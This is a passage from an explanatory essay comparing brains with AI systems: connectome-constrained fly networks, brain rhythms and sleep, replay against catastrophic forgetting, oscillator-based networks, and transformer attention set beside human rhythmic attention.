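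Byrnes thinks the Learning Subsystem could use almost any input that contains patterns, and that a computer would not need all of its machinery. He thinks the cerebellum, which contains more than half of the brain's neurons, exists to compensate for slow nerve signals. A machine with fast signals might not need one, and some people without a cerebellum live independently and hold jobs.

Innate reactions are much more specific. In *Two subsystems*, the next chapter, Byrnes gives the example of a mouse that runs from a dark shape expanding overhead, which is often a bird. Genes cannot attach this reaction to the visual cortex, because they cannot specify in advance which neurons there will learn to recognise the shape. The mouse therefore needs a second visual system in its brainstem. Human reactions to pain, heights and the sound of screaming also depend on specific signals. Their timing varies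 just as much. A mouse must flee within moments, the oxytocin pulses come minutes apart, and the body clock in the hypothalamus has a cycle of about a day.

An AGI might need only a few of these drives. Byrnes thinks it would need curiosity, and probably something that directs its attention towards people, language and technology, since a machine with curiosity alone might study the shapes of clouds forever. In human babies, the brainstem seems to direct attention towards faces and speech. An AGI might need both drives only early in training. Byrnes considers hunger, pain, fear of spiders and the social instincts unnecessary for general intelligence, and points out that some very capable people are sociopaths.

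Even a tendency to attend to people can develop without sight. A child born blind learns about people from their voices and touch. Engineers could direct a machine's attention to human affairs by choosing its training data. An AGI may therefore need some innate guidance to be competent, but no particular human sense to deliver it. An emulation would be different, because its steering circuits would still be tuned to the signals they evolved to receive.

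### Seeing with the auditory cortex

If cortex is a general learner, it should be able to use signals it does not normally receive. Researchers tested this in newborn ferrets by redirecting nerve fibres from the eye. *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes the surgery, in which they destroyed part of the midbrain where many of these fibres normally end and cut a pathway that carries sound. Fibres from the eyes then grew into the part of the thalamus that normally relays sound, which passed visual signals to the auditory cortex.

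The team later trained rewired ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. The ferrets could still identify the lights after the team destroyed the thalamus's normal visual relay, but not after the team also destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, so they were using that cortex to identify the lights. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) accept this but point out that the ferrets only had to detect a light. The test did not show that they could use this cortex to judge the orientation of a line, as researchers had claimed. *Visual influences on ferret auditory cortex* also reports that some neurons there respond to visual stimuli even in ordinary ferrets, so the visual input was not entirely new to this cortex.

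Blind people can learn something similar without surgery. *Learning visual to auditory sensory substitution reveals flexibility* describes The vOICe, which turns camera images into sound. One version scans a 64-by-64-pixel picture from side to side. Higher points produce higher notes, and brighter points produce louder ones. Trained users can recognise objects and find their way around, and the sounds activate brain areas that sighted people use for recognising faces or letters.

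Hearing, however, is a poor channel for pictures. The vOICe usually takes about a second to play one image, while a sighted person's eyes make about three rapid movements in that time. *iReach* reports that such devices tend to overload their users and that few visually impaired people have adopted them. The brain can evidently learn to use an unfamiliar code, but the code still has to deliver information quickly enough for the task. A machine could avoid this delay by taking in all the pixels at once.

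### Training a map of the fly's visual system

The fruit fly's visual system offers a small test of what a brain map can contribute to a trained network. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built a network from the system's wiring and trained the properties that a connectome does not record. The network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections.

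Its neurons do not spike. Each one has a voltage v that changes according to

T dv/dt = v₀ − v + (total input)

where v₀ is its resting level and T sets how slowly it responds. An upstream neuron with voltage u contributes s × n × max(u, 0), where n is the number of synapses and s is the strength of one synapse. The connectome supplied n, and other biological data showed whether each connection excites or inhibits. Because these neurons pass on smooth changes in voltage, visual signals can travel through the network without fading out as they did in the hobbyist's webcam-driven fly.

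Neurons of the same type share T and v₀, and all the connections between a given pair of types share s, which leaves only 734 numbers to train. Without the connectome, there would have been well over a million. The team adjusted the 734 numbers to train the network to estimate how each part of the image was moving in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film. A second network, the decoder, computed this estimate from the simulated neurons' activity. The decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself, and the simulated neurons had to keep track of what had just changed.

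The team trained 50 versions from different starting points and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 earlier studies, none of which they had used in training. Experiments had already shown whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to brightening or to darkening, and the typical response across the ten versions matched those results for all 32. The networks also identified the fly's motion-detecting cells, T4 and T5, and correctly predicted that the cells that send them input would not prefer any direction of motion.

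To find out where these successes came from, Lappalainen and colleagues removed either the training or part of the wiring data.

| What the network had | Light or dark preference | Which cells detect motion | Which direction they prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full wiring and training | Accurate | Accurate | Accurate |
| Full wiring, random values for the 734 numbers | Accurate | Poor | Poor |
| Training, with known connections and signs but no synapse counts | Accurate | Accurate | Poor |

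The wiring was therefore enough to show which cells respond to light and which to dark. Finding the motion detectors also required the task, and getting their preferred directions right required the synapse counts as well.

Even with both, the 50 networks did not all reach the same solution. One type of T4 cell responds to upward motion in real flies. It did so in some of the networks, but in others it responded to downward motion or had no preference. The average task error was 5.297 in the networks that matched the fly and 5.316 in those with the reversed cell. So a network can perform the task almost equally well with one of its main motion detectors reversed, which would be a serious fault in an emulation but hardly matters in a designed system.

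The networks learned during training how quickly each type of cell should respond. They ran at 50 updates a second because the team chose that rate for training. Other rates would presumably work, but the cells would still have to compare moments close together, because a single image contains no motion.

### How much the real wiring adds

Predicting recordings from a fly is useful to biologists, but an AI designer would want to know whether fly wiring works better than the alternatives. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) compared ten of the fly networks with ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task. Predicting no motion gave an error of about 1,210. The fly networks averaged 1,133, while ordinary networks with the same number of trainable values averaged 1,099. Larger ordinary networks, with almost a million trainable values, reached 1,029. The fly networks did worse even though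 their training data probably included many of the test clips, which should have helped them.

The fly networks did resist deliberate tampering better. Reversing their motion output took about twice as large a change to the image as for the small ordinary networks, though larger ordinary networks mostly closed the gap. Both kinds sometimes reproduced a motion illusion that fools flies, but neither reproduced another, in which flies turn in response to a stationary pattern. The fly networks also differed from one another in how they worked. When Dhawan silenced the T4 and T5 cells, 40 of the 50 could handle at most two of eight test clips, but the other ten could handle more.

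Dhawan cites a 2026 study by Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained such networks and found that good task performance is not a reliable sign that a network's cells behave like real ones. Dhawan also reports that Beiran and Litwin-Kumar showed in 2025 that recordings from a small, well-chosen set of neurons can determine much of what the wiring alone does not. A faithful copy would probably need such recordings.

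Swapping the wiring in a trained network can give a misleading measure of the wiring's value. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) reports that the trained networks did worse on mirror-image wiring, and that those that had learned the task best declined the most. A mirror-image brain has no obvious reason to be worse at seeing motion. Training had probably fitted the 734 numbers to the original wiring, which put any other wiring at a disadvantage. Retraining narrowed the gap but did not give a stable ranking.

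Correig-Fraga, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2026), in *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system*, avoided this problem by training every version identically. They connected a model of the fly's eye to the whole-brain map and taught it to distinguish colours, circles from stars, and larger from smaller numbers of dots. Every network distinguished colours easily. On shapes, the real wiring scored 64%, while networks with connections redirected at random across the brain scored 70%.

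The random networks performed better because they had many more long connections, which let signals reach more of the brain in a few steps. Correig-Fraga and colleagues conclude that the fly's wiring is efficient for the resources it uses, because it outperformed random networks with the same total length of wiring and the same mix of short and long connections. But another set of random networks, with the same total length but fewer connections that were longer on average, also outperformed the fly's wiring. Long nerve fibres take a lot of resources for an animal to grow and maintain. Engineers work under different constraints, so they have little reason to copy the fly's compromise.

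In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), a simulated fly with the real wiring reached an average of 29 of 32 targets, compared with 3.5 for a rewired version and about 2 for a random walk. A further test suggests that much of this advantage came from a single signal, which represents how attractive something is. In a smaller arena with three targets, the rewired fly normally found almost none, but when the experimenters held this signal at a high value, it found 2.55 on average, slightly more than the intact fly's 2.40. Sensory feedback was also essential, since replaying a successful fly's movements without it cut the share of targets reached from 94% to 3%.

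Wiring from mammals may be more useful. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* reports that networks based on measured wiring from mouse visual cortex outperformed unconstrained ones on decision-making tasks. This result is encouraging for brain-inspired design, but the comparison did not include the best AI systems.

### A hedge against a stall

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who promotes brain emulation, sees it as insurance in case current approaches fail to reach AGI. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, Koene (2024) starts from Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecast that the rapid growth in AI computing power will slow once the largest clusters cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. If AGI has not arrived by then, Koene argues, further progress may depend on new ideas from the brain. He favours studying whole brains because their abilities may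 depend on several methods working together.

AI progress had not stalled by late 2026, when new models were still setting records. If it does stall, engineers might find the missing ideas without neuroscience. Byrnes's argument also weakens the case for emulation as a hedge against a stall, because borrowing an idea from the brain should take less work than copying a whole brain. Human brain emulation is probably decades away, so its builders would be more likely to contribute to AI through what they learn along the way than through a finished emulation.

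The opposing view is that designed AI will arrive before connectomics can contribute much to its design. In the comments on his post, Byrnes says he expects human-level AGI before mind uploading. *New version of intro to brain like AGI safety* says that when he updated his series, he still thought language models were not AGI, because they had large gaps in their ability to plan and carry out long projects alone. Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect much of the help to go from AI to connectomics, with AI simulating circuits and finding signs of disease in their wiring.

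Brain maps could still help in designing an AI's motives, even if they come too late to help make it intelligent. IFP's *Mapping the brain for alignment* argues that current maps of mammal brains leave out the deep structures most relevant to reward, self-control and social behaviour, and that mapping these structures could suggest better ways to train AI. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* makes a similar case based on Byrnes's division of the brain. A map of these structures should also be easier to use than a map of the cortex, where much of the wiring would reflect what one individual had learned.

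Human social instincts probably rely on signals such as a face, a tone of voice or a touch. A designer who copied the circuit for sympathy into a text-only machine would have to find something in the text to activate it. If that trigger were a word like "pain", the machine might respond as strongly to a medical textbook as to a person asking for help.

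## Brain waves and sleep in people and in artificial networks

A connectome shows which neurons connect, but not the rhythms in which they fire. Electrodes on a person's scalp detect such rhythms whether the person is awake or asleep, and ordinary AI systems have nothing like them. If the rhythms serve a function that any general intelligence needs, engineers will have to copy them or find a substitute.

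Brain rhythms, or neural oscillations, often come from a loop between two kinds of neuron. Excitatory neurons activate inhibitory neurons, which then silence the excitatory ones. The inhibitory neurons lose their input and fall silent too, so the excitatory neurons can fire again. When large groups of neurons go through this cycle together, they produce a wave that electrodes can detect. Neuroscientists sort these waves into frequency bands, although the exact boundaries vary between textbooks.

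| Band | Cycles per second (hertz) | When it is prominent |
|---|---|---|
| Delta | 0.5 to 4 | Deep sleep |
| Theta | 4 to 8 | Navigation and memory, especially in the hippocampus |
| Alpha | 8 to 12 | Relaxed wakefulness with closed eyes |
| Beta | 13 to 30 | Alert wakefulness |
| Gamma | 30 to 100 | Active perception and thought |

### What the rhythms might do

The neuroscientist György Buzsáki thinks evolution has put these rhythms to use. A review of his book *Rhythms of the Brain* on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes several functions they might serve. One is to mark which cells represent parts of the same thought. For example, the cells that represent a grandmother's face, her voice and memories of her might all fire at one rhythm while their neighbours fire at another. Sandberg and Bostrom took no position on this binding idea.

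Rhythms might also route signals. A neuron is easier to trigger at some points in its cycle than at others, so two regions exchange signals best when their cycles line up. When a memory is needed, the auditory cortex may synchronize with the theta rhythm of the hippocampus, a structure essential for forming new memories, and stop afterwards. In a cat that navigates by sight and checks by smell, waves travel from a visual region to an olfactory one. If the cat switches to navigating by smell, the waves travel in the opposite direction.

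Theta waves may keep memories in order by dividing a journey into steps, so that a rat can represent where it was, where it is and where it is going. About seven gamma cycles fit into one theta cycle. If each gamma cycle carried one item, short-term memory would hold about seven items, the traditional estimate. Many psychologists now put the limit nearer four, so the match may be a coincidence.

In deep sleep, large areas of cortex alternate roughly once a second between a silent "down" state and an active "up" state. *Closed-Loop Acoustic Stimulation Enhances Sleep Oscillations But Not Memory Performance* (Henin, Borges and colleagues, 2019) describes how faster rhythms nest inside this slow one. The up state sets off spindles, which are short bursts of waves at 10 to 18 hertz. The troughs of each spindle group together even faster hippocampal bursts called ripples, at 100 to 180 hertz.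 During a ripple, hippocampal cells replay fragments of the day's activity and can fit several seconds of experience into a fraction of a second. The proposal is that the nesting delivers each fragment to the cortex when the cortex is ready to store it.

### Changing the rhythm to test it

A rhythm that accompanies memory may not help to form it, so the most useful experiments change the rhythm. *Latent Space based Memory Replay for Continual Learning in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) cites studies in which rodents learned less when researchers disrupted their brain activity during replay. Henin and colleagues describe a more precise test, in which researchers used light to trigger extra spindles in mice. The mice remembered a frightening place better only if the spindles came during the up state. Since only the timing differed, this is good evidence that the nesting of spindles in the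 up state matters.

The evidence in people is weaker. In 2013, Hong-Viet Ngo and colleagues played short bursts of noise to 11 sleepers in time with their slow brain waves. The waves grew stronger, and the sleepers remembered more word pairs in the morning. Several groups reproduced the benefit, but with smaller effects.

Henin and colleagues could not reproduce Ngo's result. They taught 120 word pairs to 19 people, who then slept in the laboratory for two nights, one with the bursts and one with the volume off. Neither the volunteers nor the testers knew which night was which, whereas in Ngo's study the testers did. The bursts strengthened the slow waves and spindles, but memory did not improve. The team found the same pattern in 12 people who napped in the afternoon between two sessions of navigating a virtual city.

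*Acoustic stimulation and other emerging approaches to enhance sleep*, a review more favourable to the method, stresses that the sound has to arrive in the up state, about 300 to 500 milliseconds after the down state begins. Sounds at random moments seem not to help memory. But poor timing does not obviously explain the failed replication, because Henin and colleagues set the delay overnight to match each sleeper's slow waves.

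Small samples are a more serious problem. Henin and colleagues calculated a 95% chance of detecting a moderate effect with their 19 volunteers, which seems too high. A standard calculation puts the chance at about 55% if "moderate" means an average gain half as large as the typical spread in gains from person to person. Their result therefore counts against a large benefit, but not against a modest one.

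*Combining Stimulation Protocols to Probe Memory Consolidation* (Sheybani, 2026) describes the results of such studies as mixed and discusses another disappointing one. Hausdorf and colleagues played the sounds to 20 people on two nights and, on one of those nights, also applied a weak electric current to the scalp. The current added no benefit, and people with higher cognitive ability remembered less with it. Since nobody spent a night without either treatment, the study cannot show whether the sounds helped. Sheybani suggests that such methods may strengthen waves at the front of the brain without matching them to those in the hippocampus. In another team's work, stimulation during sleep improved memory only when it also lined up with slow waves in the hippocampus. If that is right, synchronizing waves across brain regions matters more than making them bigger.

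### The case that rhythms are by-products

Many neuroscientists think brain rhythms are mostly a side effect. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) disagrees, but describes their view in *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness*. On this view, neurons may oscillate just because of how cells work, and physical oscillators tend to fall into step, as pendulum clocks do. The waves would then be no more important to thought than the hum of an old computer. On a milder version, the waves help the brain function, for example by keeping activity under control, but play no part in what anyone thinks or feels.

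Henin's experiments fit this view, because the waves grew and memory stayed the same, but the mouse experiment does not, since a mere by-product should not help memory more at one moment than another. Godfrey-Smith also mentions a study of waking people in which a device on the scalp made a slow rhythm more synchronised and performance on memory tasks improved. On balance, the rhythms of sleep probably serve a function in mammals. The case that gamma waves bind perception together is much weaker.

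Even useful rhythms may solve problems that only brains have. If a snake bites someone's foot, the sight reaches the brain well before the pain does, because the signal from the foot has further to travel. On one theory, a brain wave groups both signals into the same brief moment, so the person connects them. A robot's computer could record the time of each sensor reading instead. As Astral Codex Ten points out, computers have internal clocks and much faster signals, so AI may lack brain waves because it doesn't need them.

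### Sleep as a cure for forgetting

Brains and machines both have to learn new things without losing old ones. If engineers train a network to recognise cats and then train it only on dogs, it may no longer recognise cats. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

Tadros, Krishnan and colleagues gave an artificial neural network a sleep-like phase between tasks (*Sleep-like unsupervised replay reduces catastrophic forgetting in artificial neural networks*, 2022). During this phase, they fed it noise instead of real data and changed its connections by a Hebbian rule, which strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Patterns from earlier tasks reappeared spontaneously, and the network recovered abilities it seemed to have lost.

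*Biologically inspired sleep algorithm for artificial neural networks* (2019) uses a tiny network to explain how this can work. The network learned two ten-bit patterns in sequence, with five bits in common. In 78 of 100 trials, it could no longer identify the earlier pattern. But the old learning had often left differences between connections that were too small to produce the right answer. The sleep phase widened them until the network could identify the pattern again. When training on the new pattern had erased these differences, sleep could not restore the earlier pattern.

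This method uses replay, as the sleeping brain does, but none of the brain's rhythms. Engineers can also protect old learning without imitating sleep. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting?* lists three ways: mixing old examples with the new ones, training a second network to produce imitations of the old examples, and freezing the connections that matter most for earlier tasks. Mixing requires keeping the old data, and freezing leaves less room for new learning. Van de Ven, Siegelmann and Tolias (2020), in *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks*, found that imitations work well on toy problems but become hard to produce for more complicated ones.

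Large language models mostly avoid catastrophic forgetting in their main training because their text arrives in shuffled order, with subjects such as French and chemistry mixed together. According to *Sleep prevents catastrophic forgetting in spiking neural networks*, researchers originally saw this kind of mixed training as an approximation of what the brain does in sleep. An AGI that learned continuously on the job would have more trouble with forgetting because its experiences would arrive in order, as an animal's do. It would need some form of replay or a way to protect what it had already learned, but nothing suggests that it would need slow waves to do this.

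### Networks made of oscillators

Other researchers have put the oscillation itself into the network. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs one number, which *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons* (2025) likens to a real neuron's average firing rate. That number carries no information about when the neuron fires relative to its neighbours. A Kuramoto oscillator, named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto, does. Its position in its cycle, θᵢ, changes according to

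dθᵢ/dt = ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is the oscillator's natural speed and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. A positive connection pulls the two into step, and a negative one pushes them towards opposite points in the cycle.

In *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons* (2024), Miyato, Löwe and colleagues built networks from a version of these oscillators that can rotate in several dimensions. During training, the network learns which oscillators should synchronize. The team trained one on Sudoku boards with 31 to 42 digits filled in, then tested it on harder boards with 17 to 34. It solved 89.5% of them, compared with 5.2% for a standard transformer, the type of network behind most language models.

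Much of that gap comes from extra computing at test time. The oscillators ran for 128 steps instead of the 16 used in training, and they started from 4,096 different random states for each board. The team kept the answer with the lowest "energy", a measure of how much the oscillators were still pulling against one another. From a single start, the network solved 52% of boards, while a similar network without oscillators, which repeated its attention layer many times, solved 34%. This is the fairer comparison, though the energy score is also a real advantage of the design, because averaging the answers did not help. Sudoku does not require oscillation, since a conventional program can solve any valid board by trying digits and backtracking when it gets stuck.

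The oscillators also made image recognition more resistant to attack. On photographs with small changes designed to cause errors, one oscillator network classified 59% correctly, while a standard network got none right. On unaltered photographs, the oscillator network scored 89%, against 94% for the standard network. Miyato and colleagues expect the design to do badly at memory tasks, because an oscillator is always active and cannot signal that something is absent.

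Rusch and Rus (2024), in *Oscillatory State-Space Models*, used a simpler oscillator to process long sequences of data. Each unit in their model, LinOSS, behaves like a weight on a spring that the input keeps pushing:

y″ = −Ay + Bu + b

Here y is the unit's state, u is the input, A sets the stiffness of the spring, B sets how hard the input pushes, and b is a constant. The unit keeps swinging after a push, so its motion reflects earlier inputs. LinOSS stays stable as long as A is not negative, while in many other networks of this kind, engineers have to restrict the learned values tightly to stop the state from growing out of control.

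On six sets of long recordings, the better version of LinOSS classified 67.8% correctly on average, compared with 64.3% for the best rival and 58.6% for Mamba, a well-known model for long sequences. The advantage was clearest on the longest recordings, which tracked the movements of worms over almost 18,000 steps. LinOSS scored 95% on these and Mamba 71%. But rivals scored higher on three of the six sets. In another test, estimating heart rate from nearly 50,000 readings at a time, LinOSS's error was 40% lower than Mamba's.

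Rusch and Rus were inspired by brain waves, but LinOSS has no delta or gamma band. Training sets its frequencies to suit the data, and its time steps are data points rather than seconds. The version that did best on the recordings gradually loses energy, so the influence of old inputs fades. The model's success shows that spring-like oscillators store long signals well, which an engineer could have discovered without studying the brain.

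### The Continuous Thought Machine

The Japanese company Sakana AI has gone further in making timing part of how a network computes. *Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that runs through a series of internal steps, or ticks, even when its input is a still picture. Each neuron has its own small network, which computes the neuron's next output from the last few dozen signals it received.

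The machine bases its answer on how closely pairs of neurons synchronise over time. For each pair, it multiplies the two neurons' activity at each tick and adds up the results, so a pair that rises and falls together gets a high score. The team had earlier tried using the neurons' activity at a single moment, but the neurons began to oscillate by themselves, which made the machine's behaviour unstable.

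The table compares it with an LSTM, an older kind of network that also carries information from step to step. The maze figures come from a later test in *Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026).

| Task | Continuous Thought Machine | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of whether the count of −1s is odd or even, over 64 values | 100% in the best runs | 67% |
| Four sums using four handwritten digits seen earlier, with ten ticks per input | Over 96% | 21% or less |
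| Finding the whole route through a maze | 37% | 3% |

Part of the difference arises because the LSTM trains badly when it has to run for many ticks. With one tick per input, the LSTM beat the Continuous Thought Machine on the sums. The maze result is an average of three training runs that varied widely. The Continuous Thought Machine scored 72.5% on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, but the ordinary network it used to process the pictures usually scores about 78% by itself.

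Regan and colleagues found that the machine's long-term memory was weak. When it had to repeat 100 lists of random numbers between −1 and 1, its average squared error was 0.31. Answering zero every time would have given an error of 0.33, so the machine remembered almost nothing. They therefore added a separate store for long-term memory, which cut the error to below 0.05 and raised the maze score to 62%.

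They then kept the new store but replaced the timed neurons with an LSTM, and the maze score fell to 2%. This is good evidence that the neurons' use of their recent history helps, but not that waves do. Darlow and colleagues saw slow waves move across a map of the machine's neurons, although nothing in the design drives them. They do not claim that the waves have a function, and the waves may be a by-product here too. The waves have no frequency in hertz, because a tick lasts as long as the hardware takes to compute it.

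### Language models that work between questions

A language model keeps recent text in a working memory that takes more computation to use as the text gets longer. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that clears this memory at regular intervals. Before each clearing, the model stops taking in new text and goes over the recent text several times. On each pass, it updates a second memory of fixed size, which it keeps.

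In one test, the model read four strings of 24 bits. Then, without being able to look back at them, it had to work out what the first bit of each string would be after 32 rounds of a simple rule. With one pass over each string, it got all four right about 10% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing. With three or four passes, it got them all right more than 30% of the time. The team also adapted an existing language model, Ouro, and gave it arithmetic problems hidden in long passages of text. On problems with six operations, four passes raised its accuracy from 42% to 62%.

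The extra passes slow training roughly in proportion to their number. The test also barred the model from writing out reasoning before it answered. Without that rule, it could do some of the work when the question arrived, while it still had access to the text. "Sleep" here is a way to do the work before the question arrives. The model enters it when its memory is full, which might happen many times an hour or not at all.

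*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "sleep" even more loosely, for something closer to advance preparation. Before anyone asks about a document, the method gives it to a model and tells the model to write down conclusions that might be useful later. With these notes, models could match their usual accuracy on mathematics problems using about a fifth as much computation after the question arrived. If ten questions concerned the same document, the average cost per question fell by a factor of 2.5, assuming that computation while a user waits costs ten times as much as computation done beforehand. The notes helped less when the question was hard to predict, and models given plenty of time to think after the question sometimes did slightly better without them.

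### Would a simulated rhythm feel like anything?

These shortcuts would not suit an emulation. A copied person would store memories the way the brain does, so replacing sleep with shuffled training data would change what that person remembered and forgot, and the builders would have to let the emulation sleep. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an accurate model to produce its own rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith doubts that these would be the kind of brain waves that matter for feeling.

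He distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. Spikes pass from cell to cell through a network, and a computer can reproduce that pattern of cause and effect in its own hardware. Charged particles also flow back and forth across billions of cell membranes, in slower waves that span large parts of the brain. He argues that these waves are more than a large-scale view of the spikes, because the waves and spikes affect each other, though he admits that the waves' physical basis is controversial.

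Godfrey-Smith's case for linking the waves to consciousness draws on other animals. In flies, bees and octopuses, as in people, brain rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. Martyna Grabowska and her collaborators could tell from a fly's beta waves which object it was attending to. When they used a reward circuit in its brain to make a dull object more attractive, both the fly's attention and its beta waves changed. Godfrey-Smith concedes that changing the waves and seeing attention shift as a result would be more convincing. Simple rhythms also occur in jellyfish-like animals, which are probably not conscious, so oscillation alone cannot be enough for consciousness.

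He adds a more speculative argument from everyday experience. A person's mood, energy, surroundings and bodily feelings all affect what it is like to be them at any moment. He thinks a brain-wide rhythm could explain this, because many influences adjust it at once. The resemblance is suggestive but weak, since other things, such as the weather, also respond to many influences at once.

If Godfrey-Smith is right, a digital emulation could be missing something however well it behaves, because it would calculate numbers that describe brain waves without producing the waves themselves. A processor does have an electrical rhythm, its clock signal, but this is much the same whether the program is a brain emulation or a spreadsheet. He thinks future hardware might qualify if its parts worked something like cell membranes and their size and shape affected the rhythm. He is mainly concerned with feeling,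 and leaves open the possibility that a machine without such waves could be truly intelligent.

Functionalists can accept that the computer and the brain differ physically but deny that the difference matters. If the waves shape a person's thoughts, they do so by changing when neurons fire, and a detailed enough emulation would calculate that effect. The simple neurons in the fly models leave this effect out, so a functionalist might want to add it. The emulated person would then fall asleep, lose concentration and complain of headaches just as the original would.

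Godfrey-Smith thinks the brain and the computer do different things inside, whatever program the computer runs, so he is not claiming that two systems could do exactly the same things and differ in consciousness. He and functionalists disagree about which of those things matter for consciousness. Functionalists think experience is like a calculator's answers, which are still real answers when the calculator is simulated. Godfrey-Smith thinks it is at least partly like rain, which makes nothing wet when the storm is simulated.

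It would be hard to settle this by changing the waves in someone's brain and asking what they felt. People speak by sending spikes to the muscles of the mouth and throat, so a different answer would mean that some spikes had changed, and a functionalist could attribute the difference to those spikes. If changing the waves altered the person's experience but none of their spikes, they would give the same answer as before.

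## Attention in people and in transformers

Brain rhythms may control attention, among other abilities. Some psychologists think people sample a scene several times a second, even when they feel they are watching it steadily. Attention in a language model also gives more weight to some information than to the rest, but it does so in a very different way and has no rhythm.

### How a transformer weights tokens

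*Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer, gives this formula for its attention:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The model converts each token into three lists of numbers, called its query, key and value. The query represents the kind of information that would help interpret the token, the key represents the kind of information the token can supply to others, and the value holds that information. Q, K and V are tables of the queries, keys and values, and d is the length of each query and key.

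To compare two tokens, the model multiplies each number in one token's query by the matching number in the other's key and adds up the results. It divides this score by √d, where d is the length of each list, because longer lists tend to produce larger scores, which would put nearly all the weight on one token and make the network hard to train. The softmax step then raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. Finally, the model multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds up the results.

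Suppose a small model with d = 4 is processing the last word of "The cat slept", and the query for "slept" is (2, 1, 0, 0).

| Token | Key | Score | Score ÷ √4 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |
| cat | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (10, 0) |
| slept | (0, 2, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 10) |

The output is 0.09 × (0, 0) + 0.67 × (10, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 10), or (6.7, 2.4). Most of it comes from "cat", which could help the model represent who slept. In a real model the lists are much longer, and training determines how the model produces them.

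None of the three scores depends on the others, so a computer can calculate them all at once. The textbook *Machine Learning* (2025) counts this lack of sequential processing as an advantage of the method. Each layer performs the operation once for every token, usually in several parallel copies, or "heads", that can pick up different relationships between words. When a model writes text, each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The formula doesn't include elapsed time, so if a user stops typing for a week in the middle of a sentence, the weights come out the same as if there had been no pause.

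The formula also sets no limit on how many tokens the model can use. The tokens compete, since a larger weight for one leaves less for the others, but every token keeps some weight, and even "The" has 9%. *Computing with Coupled Oscillator Networks* (2026) describes a variant, sigmoid attention, that removes this competition by calculating each weight separately. In the example, the weights would be 0.50, 0.88 and 0.73, and a longer sentence would not reduce them.

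The practical limit is the amount of computation required. A text of 1,000 tokens has about half a million pairs to compare, and a text of 10,000 tokens has about 50 million.

### What people can attend to

Human vision has a much tighter limit. *Rhythmic sampling and competition of target and distractor* explains that the visual system cannot process everything it receives in depth. Objects therefore compete for processing, and a distracting object can take some away from the object a person is looking for. This limit is a problem for drivers and machine operators who have to stay alert for long periods.

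People deal with part of this problem by moving their eyes. *Rhythmic fluctuations of saccadic reaction time arising from visual competition* gives an interval of about 200 milliseconds between eye movements during active exploration, or five movements a second, somewhat more than the typical three. People can also attend to something at the edge of their vision without looking at it, which psychologists call covert attention.

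Attention can move voluntarily or involuntarily. According to *From generative AI to the brain* (2025), higher brain regions adjust the activity of sensory regions when a person chooses what to attend to, while a conspicuous object can trigger a response in the early sensory areas by itself. The paper suggests that involuntary attention could be seen as a weaker variant of transformer attention. It also notes that a transformer applies attention to a record of past states, so transformer attention involves working memory as well as perception.

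*Human attention-guided visual perception is governed by rhythmic oscillations and aperiodic timescales* (Raposo, Fiebelkorn and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight patients located a target triangle among others faster when its colour differed from the rest. They took 0.71 seconds on average to report its location, compared with 0.96 seconds when all the triangles had the same colour.

Human attention also needs time to recover. If two targets appear within about 100 to 500 milliseconds of each other, people often miss the second, an effect called the attentional blink. A transformer has no equivalent delay, because it can give large weights to two neighbouring tokens in the same calculation.

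### The evidence for a rhythm

In *Attention samples stimuli rhythmically*, Landau and Fries (2012) asked people to watch two objects at once and report changes. A flash drew attention to one object, and the change came after a delay that varied between trials. When the flash was on the right, accuracy at both objects rose and fell about four times a second, and it was high at one when low at the other, as if attention were switching between them. When the flash was on the left, the rhythm was faster, at 6 to 10 times a second.

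*Rhythmic sampling within and between objects despite sustained attention* (2013) reported sampling rhythms of 8 hertz within objects and 4 hertz between them. *Feature-Based Attention Samples Stimuli Rhythmically* describes a hypothesis that could connect these numbers, in which the brain takes eight samples a second in total and divides them between two places when it has to monitor both.

Helfrich, Fiebelkorn and colleagues looked for the rhythm inside the brain in *Neural mechanisms of sustained attention are rhythmic*. They studied 15 people with epilepsy who already had electrodes on their brains to prepare for surgery. Seven watched for a faint target, and their accuracy fluctuated at 4.0 hertz. The other eight pressed a button when they saw a clearer target, and their reaction times fluctuated at 4.1 hertz. In both groups, performance depended on where a theta wave in the frontal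 and parietal regions was in its cycle. The two tasks had different numbers of possible target locations but almost the same rhythm, which does not quite fit the idea that the brain divides a fixed number of samples among those locations.

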